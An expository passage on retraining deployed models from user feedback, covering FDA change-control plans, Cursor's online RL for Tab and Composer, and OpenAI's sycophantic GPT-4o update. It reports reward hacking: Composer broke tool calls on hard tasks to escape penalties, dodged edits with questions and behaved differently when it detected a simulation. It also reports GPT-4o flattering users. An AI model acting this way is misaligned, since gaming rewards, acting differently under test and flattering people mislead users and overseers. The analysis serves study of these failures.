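In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device. If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes specified in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks, and the August 2025 version keeps these three parts. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised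 plan must follow it or seek new authorisation for significant departures.

The 2024 guidance covers both manual and automatic updates, including those in devices that adapt continuously. It suggests that manufacturers limit automatic changes and state what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or data drift. They should keep test data separate from training data and drop any update that fails its tests. Manufacturers are also asked whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

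These safeguards would catch many faulty updates, but they might miss one that had learned from patients whom the warnings had helped. The guidance lists dozens of example questions about data and testing, including some on past unequal access to treatment and on changes in clinical practice, but none covers whether treatment prompted by the device altered the outcomes from which it will learn. Separate test data from the same wards would not reveal the problem, because the warnings would have altered those outcomes too.

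In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains an intensive care alarm to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin. Later treatment does not affect the result if the manufacturer judges each alarm by the patient's condition at that moment. But if it judges by whether the patient deteriorated afterwards, an alarm counts as false whenever staff respond and prevent the deterioration. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and staff prevent this in 20 of them. The records then show 80 false alarms instead of 60, and the retrained device may stop warning about patients like those 20.

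Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised earlier FDA principles and a European Medicines Agency paper for focusing monitoring on predictive performance. Under the 2024 guidance, which goes somewhat further, manufacturers should also monitor adverse events, and in an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer checks the retrained model against patients' outcomes. *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning enabled medical devices* (2023), by FDA and the Canadian and British regulators, Health Canada and MHRA, builds on an earlier principle that developers should monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. A manufacturer could meet that principle by logging every prediction and the treatment that followed, and by testing each update on patients whose care the model had not influenced.

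## Language models updated from their users' behaviour

The hospital in the opening example retrained its risk model once a year, on records that showed whether each patient had survived. The makers of Cursor, a code editor built around AI, developed a way to release a new version of a language model every few hours. They have no record of whether each answer was good, so they have to infer this from what users do next.

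Most developers do not let a deployed model learn this way. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers still usually train a model on human annotations or simulated tasks and then deploy it unchanged.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor first tried live learning on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Cursor used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards.

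*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. Showing a suggestion that users would accept with probability p earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so Tab should show it only when p is above 25%.

Let s be the probability that Tab shows the suggestion in a given situation. Under the basic update rule, the average change in the log-odds of showing it is proportional to

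s(1 − s)(p − 0.25).

The factor s(1 − s) measures how much Tab's behaviour varies. Suppose users would accept 45% of suggestions in some situation. If Tab makes a suggestion half the time, the expression is 0.05. If it makes one 0.1% of the time, the expression is 0.0002, so Tab learns to suggest more often 250 times more slowly.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

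### A new version every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a larger model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model.
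2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the update rule is exact only for outputs from the version that Cursor is updating. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data.

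In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins. If 10% of interactions led to a dissatisfied follow-up, reliably detecting a fall of 3.13% would take roughly 140,000 interactions with each version, which is feasible for a widely used product.

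Live training cannot replace simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks points out that a model in a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, while a user's request yields one attempt. Repeated attempts let a trainer separate the quality of an answer from the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The variance of a single outcome is 0.25 across all tasks but only 0.09 around each task's average, so a trainer who knows those averages needs about a third as much data.

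A failed attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time, but in live use it wastes a programmer's time. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds that people will not use a bad model, so it will get no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation first and uses live data only to improve a model that is already good.

### Outcomes missing from the reward

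Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer learned to get higher rewards by doing worse work. In both cases, the reward did not account for a bad outcome.

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward, Composer began to issue invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

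To see why this looked like progress, suppose Composer gets 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and can solve 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It earns +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

| | Attempts every task | Breaks the tool call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 62 | 54 |
| Failures in the data | 38 | 6 |
| Discarded examples | 0 | 40 |
| Success rate in the data | 62% | 90% |
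| True success rate | 62% | 54% |
| Average reward in the data | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The update rule shows how training produces this behaviour. Let q be the probability of a broken call on a hard task. An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If a broken call counts as a failure and earns −1, the average change in the log-odds of a broken call is proportional to

q(1 − q)(−1 − (−0.6)) = −0.4·q(1 − q),

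so broken calls become rarer. If Cursor discards them, the −1 disappears and the change is +0.6·q(1 − q). A discarded example has the same effect as a reward of zero, which is better than an honest attempt can expect on a hard task.

With random sampling and complete data, a task's difficulty cancels out of the average update, just as the weather averaged out of the thermostat's coin-toss comparison. Discarding examples also undoes this. Once the trainer removes one kind of action, the difficulty no longer cancels, and harder tasks push the model more strongly towards that action.

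Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. The penalty has to be large enough that a broken call scores worse than an honest attempt. In this example, an honest attempt scores −0.6, so a penalty of 0.5 would be too small. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed this failure.

Composer's developers found the other problem by monitoring how often it edited code. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply.

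Suppose a correct edit earns +1, a wrong edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question earns more. Asking makes sense if the user's answer would raise the chance to 80%, but a question also earns 0 if the request was already clear, and so does every further question. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, a useful question followed by an edit would earn −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3 on average. A useless question followed by an edit would earn −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, which is worse than editing at once. Cursor changed its reward function to stabilise the editing rate but has not published the details.

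A reward of zero for doing nothing suits Tab, because a programmer who is typing has not asked for a suggestion. It suits Composer less well, because doing nothing there leaves a user's request unanswered.

More exploration would not have corrected either mistake, because Composer had already tried both the good and the bad actions often enough to compare them. The mistakes came from comparing them using incomplete rewards. Excluding treated patients from a hospital's training data causes a similar error.

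### Whether real users expose errors sooner

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit mistakes, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain one. But they argue that such exploits are less likely to go unnoticed, because real users who need working code will complain, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

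That last claim is true by definition, but it ignores the difficulty. Real users were present during both failures. Their dissatisfaction with broken tool calls didn't affect the reward because Cursor discarded those examples. A separate measure revealed the drop in editing. Some obvious measures would even have improved. If Composer stopped making risky edits, a larger share of its remaining edits would persist.

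Cassano says that Composer can sometimes detect when it is in a simulation and then behaves differently, using tricks to increase its reward. Live training avoids this mismatch, and the five-hour cycle lets engineers quickly see the effects of a faulty reward and correct it. Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for errors that users notice and dislike, provided someone monitors the results, but much weaker for errors that users like.

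### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

OpenAI encountered an error of that kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

GPT-4o was updated in batches and did not learn continuously from its conversations, but users' reactions to earlier versions still influenced the next one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each one, it tested many changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model before launch.

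The only account of the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

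A model updated from user ratings can treat approval as helpfulness because the two usually occur together. Suppose users ask for opinions on their plans, and 80% of the plans are sound. An honest model and a flattering one both praise the sound plans, and users rate that praise positively 80% of the time. On the flawed plans, praise still gets 80% positive ratings, but honest criticism gets only 50%. Overall, the flattering model gets 80% positive ratings and the honest one gets 74%, even though the flattering model wrongly praises a fifth of the plans.

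An A/B test that counted these ratings would give the same result as the reward. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the gap of 6 percentage points would be about ten standard errors. The test would correctly show which version users rate more highly, but not which gives better advice. OpenAI's real A/B tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that users liked the update.

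The same example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the model is responding to a flawed plan. The main reward is 1 for honest criticism and 0 for praise, while the approval reward is 0.5 for criticism and 0.8 for praise. If the main reward has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, criticism earns more as long as w is above 0.23. If w starts at 0.35 and each of two changes reduces it by 0.08, either change alone leaves it at 0.27, and training still favours criticism. Both together reduce it to 0.19, and training favours praise.

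Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches based on testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good.

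### Other developers that learn from users

Meta has updated its social chatbots in batches, much as OpenAI updated GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which Meta released to the public on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

Nie and colleagues found that signals from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so they based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences. They also removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji. Otherwise, the reward model might have mistaken these features, which can accompany quality, for quality itself. Meta selected training examples using predictions of whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how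 to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning. Their goal was engagement, which their A/B tests measured directly, but more engagement does not necessarily mean that users benefited.

A user's next message may be more informative than a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on people's follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The models became better at following instructions without losing other abilities. Because the training used existing logs, this result does not show what happens when the updated model shapes the next set of conversations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes selective updates, because a follow-up may give no reliable reason for a lasting change, or may support one only for certain tasks.

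Few developers are known to update a deployed model continuously from users' behaviour. In *RL in Real Life*, the investment firm Greylock names Cursor and Cognition as early adopters, with rewards based on whether users accept code suggestions. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that Grok 4.20 was receiving weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post by the retailer BASENOR. But weekly upgrades do not show that users' reactions serve as rewards. The open-source project RLinf has published a system modelled on Cursor's, and *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* suggests testing it first on users who have opted in.

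It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the product Grok Build in December (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). Data from Cursor's users have also gone into a larger model, Grok 4.5. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026).

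### Where the variation comes from

A language model normally has a built-in probe, because it picks each token at random according to probabilities that it calculates from the preceding text. The same request can therefore produce different replies. Like the thermostat's coin tosses, this randomness doesn't depend on anything missing from the log, such as the user's mood or skill, so it avoids confounding.

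Much of this variation affects only the wording, though. Composer can write two replies that differ in every sentence and still edit the code both times without asking a question. To learn whether questions help, the developer needs overlap for that choice, meaning that Composer sometimes asks and sometimes edits at once in the same kind of session.

Variety among users produces new situations, and in simple recommender systems it can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. But if a model praises every plan, the data won't show how users react to criticism, however varied the plans are. Users who dislike a model may also leave, so the data will lack their later reactions.

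Competing checkpoints also provide variation, much as switching between feedback rules helps to identify the process a regulator controls. If a company randomly assigns users to two checkpoints at the same time, it can measure which performs better. Comparing successive checkpoints is less reliable, because the users of each may have been programmers in different time zones. Even in a randomised test, the checkpoints can differ in all their weights, so the result does not show which change in behaviour made the difference. If both checkpoints also learn from shared data, the test can hide the benefit of exploration.

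A developer could randomise one behaviour directly. If it received a million suitable requests a day, it could make the model ask a clarifying question in a random 1% of them and record which ones. The standard error of the satisfaction rate among those 10,000 users would be at most half a percentage point. The experiment would annoy some people whose requests were already clear, and it would measure only the outcomes the developer chose to record.

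### Reinforcement learning reduces variety

Training on rewards tends to remove the variation that random sampling provides. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Ordinary training on examples teaches a model to give each answer with the matching probability, which makes it right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards 100% "yes". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that maximising the average reward can concentrate most of the probability on a single output.

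Researchers track this loss with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. In the example, entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured the entropy of the first token in each reply and found that it fell steadily during training, as the replies became more alike in meaning and style. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies consistently report a rapid fall in entropy when models train on problems whose answers a computer can check.

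*STARE* (2026) points out that the loss of variety also limits how long training can usefully continue, because repeated attempts at the same problem become alike. Making the sampling more random delays this but does not prevent it. Some researchers instead add a bonus for rare answers, similar to the one in the UCB pricing algorithm. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this can preserve variety while improving accuracy.

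Falling entropy may mean that a model has stopped making mistakes or dropped redundant phrasing, but it may also mean that the model has lost useful ways of solving a problem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that the overall figure cannot distinguish these cases, and proposes measuring how many different strategies remain among the successful answers. A model that learns from users should lose bad habits without losing options that might suit future users.

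Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems. Few published studies appear to measure how fast variety shrinks when rewards come from live users. Cursor's fall in editing shows that one behaviour can displace another in a live system, but a faulty reward caused that change.

### Language models as experimenters

A language model that works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal, could in principle design its own probes. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, tested how well 13 models do this. In each simulated task, the agent had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, with a limited budget for observations or experiments. The variables had meaningless names, so the agent could not rely on memorised knowledge.

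In 94.5% of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace to a cause, the agent reached its conclusion before it had enough evidence. In a comparison of six models, most ran no more than one controlled experiment per task, in which they changed a single variable and held the others fixed. An experiment without such control can show that a variable has an effect, but not whether the effect is direct.

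Given the results of controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks, compared with 9 of 15 when the experiments had left the other variables free. But it ran no controlled experiments itself in another 15 tasks, where it knew the causal structure and only had to measure the effects.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Change | Tasks solved exactly | Effect on controlled experiments |
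|---|---|---|
| A budget 125 times larger | From 17% to 78% | Still absent from 85% of tasks |
| A limit on how much data one purchase could buy | From 21% to 64% | Share of tasks with one rose from 22% to 73% |
| Written five-step instructions, for three models | 87%, 73% and 40% | From none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per task |

GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without instructions and solved every task, so not all language models have this weakness. A simple statistical procedure also succeeded in 299 of 300 trials with the standard budget, so the tasks did not require unusual ingenuity.

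These agents investigated a simulated world within a single task, and the experiments did not change their weights, so good results would not show that a developer's training loop collects informative data. Unlike real conversation logs, the simulations also had no hidden common causes. An agent that can design controlled experiments might still help engineers find out why an update changed users' behaviour.

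### Which guarantees carry over

Some results from the simpler cases do not depend on what is inside the system, so they also apply to language models. Others rely on a linear process, a short list of options or a known form of demand.

| Result in a simpler case | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| A randomised comparison measures an action's effect | Holds for comparisons between versions and for any behaviour that the developer randomises, but only for the recorded outcomes |
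| Weighting by recorded probabilities corrects for unequal exposure | Holds in principle, but the weights become extreme for long replies |
| Persistent excitation makes the estimates converge to the true parameters | No direct counterpart, because different weights can produce the same outputs |
| Strong enough excitation keeps an adaptive controller's signals bounded | No proven counterpart for a model and its users |
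| A gradually shrinking probe keeps regret close to √T | No proven counterpart, because the proofs assume a much simpler and unchanging environment |
| Varied users can replace deliberate exploration | Proved for two options with linear rewards, with no counterpart for open-ended replies |

The update rule that Cursor used for Tab also guarantees that, if the data are complete and come from the current version, a small enough step in the direction of the average update increases the expected reward. A single update can still lower it, and the guarantee does not show that the reward measures what users need.

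Old data can meet the requirement only if it is corrected. The trainer would have to multiply each reply's reward by the ratio of the reply's probability under the new version to its probability under the old one. If the new version makes each token just 5% more likely, the ratio for a reply of 200 tokens is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a few replies could dominate the update. Capping the ratio limits this but introduces bias, as it does for recommender systems. Cursor's short cycle reduces the need for correction. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user responds, which would make a short cycle harder to maintain.
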